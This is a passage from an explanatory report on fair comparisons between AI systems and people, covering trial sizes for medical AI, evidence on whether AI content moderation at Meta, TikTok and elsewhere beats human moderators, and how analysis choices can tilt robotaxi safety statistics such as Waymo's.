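| Severe harm from a missed diagnosis (invented rate) | 1 in 10,000 | 940,000 | 7 million |

These figures assume that researchers assign individual patients. Assigning clinicians instead requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for 1.5 times as many. They report an estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as admissions and deaths.

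In a smaller study, the absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm among 20,589 visits in the AI group. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 7,000, or nearly 60 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Even that limit assumes staff noticed and reported every case.

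Very large trials are easier to run within routine screening. In MASAI, a computer assigned each mammogram automatically, the regional cancer registry helped identify the cancers, and only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. Confirming the 12% reduction in interval cancers would require a trial of about 1.2 million women. If EDITH splits its 700,000 women equally and the Swedish rate applies, it could detect a reduction of about 15%.

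## How can AI content moderation be compared with human moderators?

Moderation errors are hard to measure because no laboratory test can settle whether a moderator was wrong to delete a joke, the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a radiologist missed a cancer. The companies claiming that their AI is safer also control most of the posts that outsiders would need to check.

Companies are already replacing moderators with AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would soon rely less on outside firms and more on AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) put AI's share of the company's content review at half by June. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, said Meta wanted the share to pass 90% for some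 kinds of content by the end of the year.

### What the usual figures measure

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed posts that AI found | How AI and people divide the work of detection | Violations that nobody found, wrong removals |
| Removals per day | The volume of enforcement | The total number of violations, wrong removals |
| Accuracy on a reviewed sample | Agreement with whoever labelled the sample | Posts unlike those in the sample |
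| Share of views that land on violating posts | How often users see violations | Wrong removals, and other causes of a change, such as how the platform ranks posts |

In 2025 TikTok told the Financial Times that AI identified and removed over 85% of the content it took down for breaking its guidelines, according to TechSpot's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, of which AI finds 85 and people find 15. AI's share is 85% whether the platform had 100 violating posts or 1,000. If the company dismisses most of its moderators and the rest find only 3 posts while AI still finds 85, AI's share rises to 85 out of 88, or 97%, although the platform catches 12 fewer violations.

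TikTok's own figure for January to April 2026 was 97%. The rise could be due to better AI or less human review, and the percentage alone can't show which. The two figures also may not use the same definition.

Removal counts have a similar weakness. Meta says its new systems find 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. It doesn't say how many attempts there are, how many harmless messages the systems block, or how many scams the review teams catch and the AI misses. Each of two imperfect moderators will nearly always catch something the other missed, so one side's extra catches can't show which is better.

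Only a random sample of posts can show how much harmful content human and AI moderators both missed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) provides one for Bluesky, a social network that moderates with both people and AI. The researchers judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had acted on to be unsafe, so most of those decisions were sound by their standard. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, which suggests that moderation misses a good deal of harmful content.

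The gap was much wider on Twitter, now X. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took representative samples of all public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. If AI had found every hateful tweet that Twitter removed, the company could have reported an AI detection share of 100% while about 80% of hateful tweets stayed online.

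### What Meta and TikTok have disclosed

In 2025 Meta said it was beginning to see language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). By November 2026 the claim was broader. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that repeats the Financial Times report's averages of 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more violations found.

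| Claim | Human baseline | Sample | Not given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2026: twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, over 60% fewer mistakes | Its review teams | "Early tests" | Number of posts, human error rate, who judged the answers |
| Meta, March 2026: 5,000 more scam attempts found a day | Existing review teams | Not stated | Total attempts, false alarms, scams only people caught |
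| Meta, November 2026: 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations found | "Humans" | "Latest tests" | Number of posts, languages, kinds of content, who judged the answers |
| TikTok, 2025: AI identified and removed over 85% of removed content | None | Content removed for breaking its guidelines | Missed violations, wrong removals |
| TikTok, January to April 2026: AI removed 97% of harmful content detected, 99% of that before anyone viewed it | None | Harmful content detected | Missed violations, wrong removals |

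Only Meta's figures compare AI with people. The November figures are more informative than the March ones because they describe an average, while the March figures cover one kind of content that the company picked from its early tests.

Even if the 13% reduction is real, AI could make more mistakes in total. If the figure is a rate per decision and AI reviews twice as many posts as people did, it would make 74% more mistakes (2 × 0.87 = 1.74). Meta also doesn't say which model it tested. The Decoder reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

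Chance is a smaller concern than which human moderators Meta used for comparison and who decided that they were wrong. If people are wrong in 5% of decisions, a test with 80% power to detect 13% fewer mistakes needs about 17,000 posts in each group, which Meta can easily review.

Meta employees dispute that moderation has improved. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes teams cut by half or two thirds and automated tools that remove legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month.

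These accounts don't refute the 13% figure, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than people can still make many. The takedown count also depends on who reports cases to the group, lacks a measure of exposure such as the number of posts reviewed, and doesn't separate AI's decisions from people's. But employees also told the Guardian that users now find it harder to reach someone who can correct a mistake. If so, the service as a whole could have become worse for users who are wrongly treated, even if AI's first decisions are better.

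### A billion posts

Violations are much rarer in real moderation than in most test sets. For example, an AI system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity might examine a billion posts, of which 0.1% break the rules.

| | Violating posts | Acceptable posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes | 900,000 | 9,990,000 |
| AI leaves up | 100,000 | 989,010,000 |

The system makes 0.9 million correct removals and about 10 million wrong ones, so 92% of its removals are mistakes. Its specificity would have to be 99.91% for half of its removals to be right, and 99.99% for nine in ten to be right.

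Human reviewers usually see only posts that software or users have flagged, which makes their record look much better. Suppose reviewers with the same sensitivity and specificity as the AI check the 10.9 million posts it wanted to remove, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They remove 810,000 violating posts and about 100,000 acceptable ones. Only 11% of their removals are wrong, compared with 92% of the AI's, although the two are equally skilled. The reviewers also let through 90,000 violations that the AI had caught.

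Human moderators couldn't review as many posts as the AI does. At 100 posts an hour, the speed Tonneau and colleagues assume, reading a billion posts in one eight-hour day would take 1.25 million reviewers. A platform therefore has to choose between AI alone and AI with people checking some of its decisions, so a test should compare those two systems.

Test sets in which half the items are violations hide this problem. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos, 823 of them risky. All four researchers worked for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. They ranked the moderators by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations). People scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. Reviewing all the videos cost $974 with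 people and $28 with the cheaper of the two best models.

The published scores also imply roughly how often each moderator flags a safe video. The table applies those rates to 10,000 videos, 1% of which are risky.

| Moderator | F1 in the study | Risky videos caught, of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 97 | 240 | 29% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.91 | 98 | 2,250 | 4% |
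| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 83 | 640 | 12% |

The F1 scores differ by only 0.07, which obscures an approximately ninefold difference in false alarms. Gemini also ranks above GPT-4o in the study, but a platform that cares about wrongly flagged videos might prefer GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems perform, though the same arithmetic applies to any model.

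Tonneau and colleagues found that on Twitter's real mix of posts, 0.29% of which were hateful, no AI system could catch most hate without also removing many acceptable tweets. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision. Many false alarms were rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group, or tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it.

### Who decides what breaks the rules?

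The reviewers' score of 0.98 in Zefr's study depends on who marked the answers. Reviewers labelled the videos, a senior colleague checked a sample of those labels, and the resulting set served as the answer key for the models. On videos the colleague didn't check, a model that disagreed with the reviewer was automatically counted as wrong.

In one case, all six models classed a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as violent content, but the reviewer had not. The senior colleague who checked the case agreed with the models. Without that check, six correct answers would have counted as errors against the answer key.

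The choice of adjudicator can change the result substantially. In a hypothetical case, a human reviewer judges 90% of posts correctly and an AI system judges 95% correctly, and their errors are unrelated.

| Who decides the correct answer | Reviewer's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer | 100% | 86% |
| A second reviewer, also right 90% of the time | 82% | 86% |
| Experts who are always right | 90% | 95% |

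An AI system can be more accurate than a human reviewer and still score much worse if the reviewer's own decisions are the answer key. The comparison can also favor the AI system if the grader is another AI model with the same blind spots, because it will approve mistakes that people would have caught.

According to The Decoder, Meta trained its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model scored against similar decisions can at best appear to match the reviewers. It may be better than any one of them, because random errors tend to cancel out over many training examples, but only a test with independently determined answers could show this. Errors that the reviewers share, such as misreading a dialect, don't cancel out, and the model will learn them.

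Reviewers disagree a lot. In the Twitter study, agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral scored 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one analysis of 423 tweets that at least one of the three annotators had called hateful, all three had done so for only 103. Agreement was much higher in the Bluesky study, at 0.81, but the annotators were two of the paper's own authors, who probably shared an understanding of the rules.

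Raw agreement can hide this problem when violations are rare. The Twitter annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across the eight languages. Nearly all the tweets were obviously not scams, so annotators could agree on those and still disagree about most of the suspicious ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses experts as adjudicators, finds a smaller gap between models and humans than Zefr's comparison does. It compares models with a single trained, non-expert reviewer in two policy areas. Individual leading models scored modestly lower than the reviewer on F1, but a majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of the reviewer in one area and 0.6 in the other. In the first area, the three models also wrongly flagged acceptable content no more often than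 the reviewer did.

A majority vote of three human reviewers beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points. Using three people instead of one therefore made more difference than replacing one person with three models. Meta's "humans" could mean a single reviewer or a majority vote of three. The gap is also small enough that newer models may have closed it.

A fair comparison also requires giving the model and the human moderators the same instructions. The Twitter annotators looked for direct attacks on protected groups or incitement to violence against them. GPT-5.1's instructions also listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been posts that it was told to flag and the annotators were not.

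*The Gray Area* (2026) usefully separates Reddit comments that moderators disputed from those they didn't, and tests six models on each group. It scores both groups against the final moderation decision. This is reasonable for undisputed comments, but for disputed ones the model must guess which moderator prevailed, so a low score there doesn't show bad judgement.

### Missed threats and deleted jokes

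A single count of mistakes treats a missed death threat and a deleted joke as equal. In this invented case, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on the same posts:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes deleted | 98 | 77 |
| Threats missed | 2 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 87 |

The AI misses five times as many threats. It deletes 21 fewer jokes than human moderators but misses 8 more threats, so it does more harm than they do if missing a threat is more than about 2.6 times as bad as deleting a joke. Wrong removals also vary in severity. Deleting a joke is a nuisance, but closing a journalist's account before an election could silence important reporting.

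*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of AI moderators, reports false alarms and misses separately for this reason. One of its models, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to flag everything. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini had a competitive overall score but missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content. The test doesn't include human moderators, so it can't show whether they would have missed less.

The worst violations are the hardest to study because they are rare. In the Twitter study, violent hate made up 0.025% of all tweets and about one in twelve hateful tweets. A random sample of 30,000 tweets would contain only seven or eight examples of violent hate, too few to compare two moderators.

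### Counting views instead of posts

When harm is to an audience, views measure exposure better than the number of posts does, because a threat seen by a million people does more harm than one seen by ten, yet each counts as one post. Counting views also accounts for how quickly posts are removed. Suppose AI removes 80% of violating posts before anyone sees them, while human moderators remove 90%, but only after each post has had half of its eventual views. The moderators remove more posts, but they prevent 45% of the harmful views, while AI prevents 80%.

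In one of its March claims, Meta said that an AI system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. The number of views is closer to a measure of harm than the number of scam attempts found, but Meta didn't describe a comparison group or report how many honest ads the system blocked in the announcement.

Tonneau and colleagues had no view counts, so they used likes, replies and shares in a tweet's first ten minutes instead. They simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and people review the highest-ranked ones. The AI was much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. The 3.2% of tweets it scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the combined system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

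The study recommends leaving final decisions to people. Its simulation supports using AI to direct their attention, but it can't show that people make better decisions, because it assumes that they respond correctly to every hateful tweet they review. That assumption is optimistic, given how often the annotators disagreed. Giving each tweet to three reviewers, as the simulation does, would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them.

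### Averages across languages

Meta's 13% is an average, and an average can improve while some users get much worse moderation. Suppose human moderators make mistakes in 5% of decisions in every language.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 4,500 | 3,150 |
| Another language | 10,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 140% more in the second language.

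AI models' scores for detecting hateful tweets vary widely between languages. Tonneau and colleagues measured how well the best model for each language ranked hateful tweets above others, with a maximum score of 1. The scores were 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the Turkish result, because the Turkish annotators agreed more than those in any other language. The scores also depend on how common hate is in each language, so they don't measure the models' skill alone.

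Levi and colleagues also found that models did worse outside English. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages. AI should also be compared with the human moderation currently available in each language. If a platform has no reviewers who speak a language, even mediocre AI may be an improvement.

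### Appeals and easy cases

Platforms can count how many removals they reverse on appeal, which makes the reversal rate a tempting measure of error. TikTok describes such a process in a filing with California's attorney general. The company tells people when it removes their content, gives a reason and lets them appeal. But people appeal only if they notice the removal, care about it and think they might win. In this invented example, AI makes twice as many wrong removals as people but has a lower reversal rate:

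| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong removals that users appeal | 150 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 120 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Making appeals harder would lower the share of removals that are overturned, and so would letting the same AI hear the appeals, since it would probably repeat its first decision. Appeals against removals also don't measure how many violations were left online. User reports identify some of these violations, but miss any that nobody saw or bothered to report.

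The bias can also enter the AI through its training data. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from human decisions in appeals. Those cases are useful because a person has looked at them twice, but they over-represent removals that users contested.

Error rates after a rollout are also hard to compare because AI and people no longer handle the same posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which AI decides easy cases quickly and people handle those that depend on culture, context or unclear intent. This makes AI's error rate look better by comparison, as in the clinic that kept only its easy patients for AI. Meta's plan also reserves the most complex decisions for people, but it gives AI work on drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Comparing the two error rates could therefore favour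 either AI or people.

### What EU law makes platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to publish some of the missing data. Under Article 15, their transparency reports must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. They must also state how many moderators they have for each language, how many complaints they received from users about their decisions, and how many decisions they reversed.

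Outsiders can use the reports for some checks. Tonneau and colleagues took their moderator numbers from X's 2023 report and found that staffing didn't match need. German content had enough moderators to meaningfully reduce exposure to hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese content remained "effectively unmoderated". Readers can also look for languages in which a company reports a higher rate of automated errors.

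But the figures required by the Digital Services Act can't show whether AI moderates better than people, because the Act doesn't require a matching error rate for human reviewers or an estimate of the violations that everyone missed. Article 15 also doesn't define an error. If one company counts decisions reversed on appeal and another has experts recheck a random sample, their error rates measure different things. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect data for a common template, which makes their reports easier to compare but doesn't independently establish which decisions were correct.

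The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. Even if AI makes every first decision, the system being tested therefore still includes people, and a company cannot claim that AI has replaced all its human moderators.

### A fair test

A fair test would begin with a random sample of everything on the platform, including posts that nobody flagged. Researchers would draw the sample before the AI or the human moderators act, because a removed post stops collecting views. They would need a separate sample for each language. They could also give posts with more early views a higher chance of selection, so that the sample reflects what people see.

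Random sampling is inefficient when violations are rare. At Twitter's average rate of hate, 30,000 random tweets would contain about 87 hateful ones. Researchers could instead take 15,000 from the 3.2% of tweets that AI scores as most suspicious and 15,000 from the rest, which would yield about 700. They would then weight the results to restore the real proportions. They need the second group because its 22 or so hateful tweets represent half of the hate on the platform, the half that AI is most likely to miss. However, 22 tweets would still be too few for a precise estimate of how much AI misses.

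The AI and the human reviewers should judge the same posts separately, with the same rules, images and surrounding conversation. The humans should work at their normal speed and in the arrangement the company plans to replace, whether that is one person or a vote of three.

Experts who speak the language would then decide who was right, without knowing which answer came from AI. They could start with the posts on which the two sides disagree, since a shared mistake adds one to both totals and doesn't change the difference. Suppose the sides judge 20,000 posts, all with equal weight, and the experts' verdicts are as follows:

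| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 19,270 | 330 |
| AI wrong | 270 | 130 |

People make 460 mistakes and AI makes 400, or 13% fewer. The difference of 60 comes entirely from the 600 posts on which they disagree, and its 95% confidence interval is about 60 ± 1.96 × √600, or 12 to 108. The percentage also depends on the mistakes that both make. If they shared 1,000 mistakes instead of 130, AI would still make 60 fewer, but the reduction would be only 4.5%. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the posts on which AI and people agree.

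Experts will disagree too, so at least three should judge each post, and the researchers should report results separately for posts on which all the experts agreed. If the AI does better only on the disputed posts, its advantage may reflect one reading of the rules. The researchers should also report missed violations and wrong removals separately, by language and severity.

Judging a fixed set of posts doesn't measure speed, appeals or how offenders adapt. To measure these, a platform could randomly assign accounts to its existing process or to the new AI system. It would then compare how many views violating posts received and how many wrong removals still stood a month later, again using blind expert review of random samples. Only the platform can run this test. Outside researchers might be able to get the posts for the fixed-set test, because the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers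 request data from very large platforms to study risks to society.

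## Which analysis choices can tilt the result, and how can they be checked?

Comparing an AI system with people requires choosing an outcome, a period, an area and a benchmark. Several choices are usually defensible, so an analyst who tries them all and publishes only the best result can mislead readers without stating a false number.

### One dataset, many true answers

Teoh and colleagues published enough detail in the IIHS study to show how much the choice matters. Every row below uses the same crash reports, police records and mileage.

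| Crashes included | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 | 68% lower |
| 2023 only | 57% lower |
| 2024 only | 71% lower |
| Phoenix only | 76% lower |
| San Francisco only | 35% lower |
| Austin only | 3% higher |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Crashes with cyclists | 19% higher |

Waymo could advertise the 91% while an opponent warned about the cyclists, and both would be quoting the study correctly. Teoh and colleagues reported all the results and led with the broadest one. Readers have a problem when a study reports only one result and doesn't say how many others the analyst tried. Four outcomes, three periods, five areas and two benchmarks give an analyst 120 results to choose from.

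Waymo has changed its analysis choices over time and lists the changes in its release notes, so outsiders can judge each one. In October 2024 it began counting injuries of unknown severity, which made its record look worse, and began reweighting the human benchmark by location, which made its record look better. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its website but kept them in the downloadable files. IIHS found a smaller advantage for police-reportable crashes than for injury crashes, so the removal probably made the website's results look better, although Waymo's stated reason, gaps in California's police data, is a good one.

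The choice of period is especially easy to abuse. Suppose human drivers would have 16 crashes in every 10 million miles, and a fleet has 20, 12, 8 and 16 crashes in four successive blocks of 10 million miles. Over all four blocks, the fleet has 12.5% fewer crashes than human drivers would. If the company counts only the middle two blocks, it can report 37.5% fewer.

Scanlon and colleagues describe several legitimate reporting windows: a single software version, blocks of equal mileage, a rolling window of the most recent miles, all miles to date, or a period chosen to match the human data. Each suits a different question. The rolling window, for example, shows how the cars drive now. Scanlon and colleagues recommend choosing the window before any analysis.

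### Testing again as the miles accumulate

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the machine is exactly as safe as people. If the analyst tests five times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, and announces the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. That is less than the 23% for five tests on separate data, because each new test reuses the earlier miles. About half of these false findings would make the machine look safer than people, and the rest would make it look more dangerous.

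Medical researchers deal with this by setting stricter limits for each test, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same limit every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets very strict limits early on, when there is little data, and keeps the limit for the last test close to 5%. The table gives the limit that a result's *p*-value must fall below. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the machine and people were equally safe.

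| Test | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total false-alarm risk | 14% | 5% | 5% |

These limits assume a planned number of tests. A fleet that keeps driving has no fixed number of tests, so a confidence sequence suits it better. This is a series of intervals, wider than ordinary ones, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however many times analysts check the data.

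Correcting for repeated tests doesn't stop an analyst from switching outcomes, so researchers also need to publish a plan. Scanlon and colleagues want companies to state their questions, data sources, crash outcomes, corrections for confounding and power calculations in advance, ideally before the fleet has driven far. Waymo fixes the time of its first test by waiting until a power calculation shows it has enough miles. But it then updates its results with each release of federal data, using 95% intervals that are not adjusted for repeated testing.

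Waymo's effect is too large for repeated tests or selective reporting to have produced it by chance. Its fleet had 183 injury crashes, against 1,024 expected from human drivers. That is 26 standard deviations below the expected number, while even the first O'Brien–Fleming limit, which corrects for repeated tests, requires only 4.6. For serious injuries, even if Waymo had run a million analyses and published only the best, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a result as good as 3 crashes against 58 expected.

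The choice of benchmark is a bigger concern for Waymo than chance, because correcting for chance can't fix a human rate that is too high. For example, using the IIHS rate for San Francisco lowers Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 71%.

Weaker results are more vulnerable to repeated testing. A *p*-value of 3% would be significant in a single test, but it would not meet any of Pocock's five limits or the first four of O'Brien and Fleming's.

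### Eleven crash types in five cities

Waymo sorts crashes into eleven types and reports on five cities, which allows 55 comparisons for each outcome. If its cars were exactly as safe as human drivers in all of them, about three comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 94%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Waymo reports 16 comparisons by crash type for all cities combined and marks 14 as significant. At the corrected threshold of 0.31% (5% ÷ 16), 13 of the 14 remain significant in an exact Poisson calculation. The exception is a leftover category of airbag crashes, with 2 crashes against about 9 expected.

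The correction covers only the comparisons a reader knows about. Waymo's injury chart omits two of the eleven crash types, head-on and reversing crashes between vehicles. Subtracting the nine charted types from the published totals leaves about 16 crashes for these two, compared with about 35 expected from human drivers. The omission didn't hide a bad result, but readers have to do the subtraction or open the data files to find that out.

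Results for a single crash type can also change considerably between releases. Waymo's earlier table showed 69% fewer secondary crashes with injuries (crashes that follow from an earlier collision) than expected, while its latest table shows 59% fewer. Over the same period, the reduction in rear-end injury crashes grew from 44% to 48%. An analyst who picks the type with the best result at one date should expect its advantage to shrink later, because part of it was probably luck.

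Critics can also be selective about the results they cite. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes on the Idea That Robotaxis Are* cites a study in which automated vehicles generally had fewer accidents than human-driven ones but had 5.25 times the accident rate at dawn and dusk. That could be a real weakness. To judge it, readers would need to know how many conditions the researchers compared and whether they had a reason to expect trouble at dawn and dusk before they saw the data.

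### When a difference is not significant

Teoh and colleagues compared ten types of crash and found a statistically significant difference in three. The results for the other seven don't show that Waymo's cars and human drivers are equally safe. For example, Waymo had 85% fewer collisions with fixed objects, but that figure is based on one crash, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.02 to 1.09.

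Waymo's airbag data have the same problem. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 68% lower than that of human drivers to 31% higher. To show that the two rates are equal to within 10%, the whole confidence interval for their ratio would have to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, which would take at least about 380 crashes.

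### What the checklists catch

The main checklist for driving studies is RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations from a working group with members from companies, insurers and universities. Some of the detailed items are "required", such as matching the units on both sides of the comparison and using cautious assumptions. Others are only "recommended", including adjusting for differences in driving conditions and explaining why the researchers left outcomes out.

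Waymo has published an assessment of its methods against the checklist. Waymo staff helped write the checklist and did the assessment, so the assessment shows how Waymo justifies its methods but isn't an independent audit.

RAVE is also the starting point for an ISO standard, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which was still a working draft in June 2026. The standard will cover studies of crashes after deployment but exclude simulations, near misses and ethics, so it won't provide a way to judge Waymo's simulated comparison with an attentive driver.

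Medicine has older and stricter reporting standards. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, such as the version of the AI system, how people used its output and what errors it made. STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy, with extra items on where the test data came from.

| Pitfall | RAVE | CONSORT-AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms counted differently on each side | Requires researchers to address it | Requires defined outcomes | Requires a description of the reference diagnosis |
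| Different conditions or patients | Recommends an adjustment | Requires details of randomisation and of both groups | Requires details of the patients and their selection |
| Outcomes chosen after seeing the data | Recommends reasons for exclusions, but no advance plan | Requires planned outcomes and any changes | Requires researchers to separate planned from exploratory analyses |
| Repeated tests | No item | Requires an explanation of interim analyses | No item |
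| Many comparisons | No correction | Separates planned from exploratory analyses, but no correction | Separates planned from exploratory analyses, but no correction |
| Patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed | Not applicable | No specific item | Requires an account of missing results |
| Funding | No item | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |

RAVE's biggest gap is that it doesn't call for a registered analysis plan, even though crash data arrive continuously and it is very tempting to keep testing. The ISO draft could still add this requirement. The medical standards cover more, but they mainly require disclosure. A trial can comply with CONSORT-AI and still compare the AI system with tired or inexperienced doctors, as long as the trial report describes them. Content moderation has no comparable checklist, and the EU's template for platform reports lets companies decide what counts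 as an error.

### Who did the analysis, and with whose data?

Most studies comparing driverless cars with human drivers have authors from the company being studied. Scanlon and four colleagues at Waymo say they published eight such studies in two years.

Company researchers know the data best, but they have a stake in the result and can choose which findings to publish. Peer reviewers are less able to catch selective publication than faulty methods, because they can assess only the analyses in the paper.

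Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of automated vehicles' safety. "We don't have the raw data," he said. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location data on its website. Liu also wants experiments that control conditions such as weather.

Whether Waymo's raw data is public depends on what "raw data" means. Waymo publishes files listing its miles by area, the federal report number and outcome of each crash, and the human crash counts used for comparison. Outsiders can use these files to recalculate every result on Waymo's website or try a different benchmark. They can't check the mileage against the cars' records, or watch the videos that Waymo's staff use to decide whether an airbag went off in another vehicle. An independent auditor could check a random sample of those records and videos without making passengers'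 journeys public.

Another option is a partnership like PARTS, which Scanlon and colleagues describe. In it, the US government and carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market study driver-assistance features together. The carmakers give their data to the MITRE Corporation, an intermediary that protects commercial secrets.

The IIHS study is more independent than Waymo's own, but it still used Waymo's mileage data and crash narratives, and nearly all the narratives were partly redacted.

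Teoh and colleagues recommend changes to the federal data that would leave less to the judgement of either companies or researchers. Besides mandatory mileage reports, they want NHTSA to:

- mark one primary record for each crash and ban fully redacted narratives
- use standard codes for the type of crash and for damage, such as a dented panel or a broken sensor
- grade injuries on the scale that police use
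- record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact.

Axios reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements.

### When agreement between studies counts

Waymo's adjusted crash counts, the IIHS recount and the Swiss Re insurance study all find that Waymo's cars do much less harm per mile than human drivers. Each method could be wrong for a different reason, but three such errors would be unlikely to all favour Waymo by a similar amount, so the agreement strengthens the claim.

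Similar results for very different systems don't confirm that either figure is accurate. Teoh and colleagues describe their 68% reduction as consistent with earlier findings of 64% and 55%, but the 64% comes from a 2017 study of a different system, Google's self-driving cars with human supervisors on board.

Adding more studies also doesn't remove errors in the data they share. Suppose three methods each have an independent error of about 10 percentage points and share another error of the same size. One method alone has a typical error of about 14 points. Averaging the three reduces it only to about 12, and averaging a hundred such methods would not bring it below 10. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that, in general, more data helps only if it reduces uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

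All three methods use the mileage Waymo reports. If the company overstated its miles, all its crash and claim rates would be too low by the same proportion. But this would explain the whole reduction in injury crashes only if Waymo had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. Waymo also reports mileage to California's regulator, so it would have had to falsify those figures too. An error that large is very unlikely, but a mileage audit would be a better safeguard than another study using the same total.
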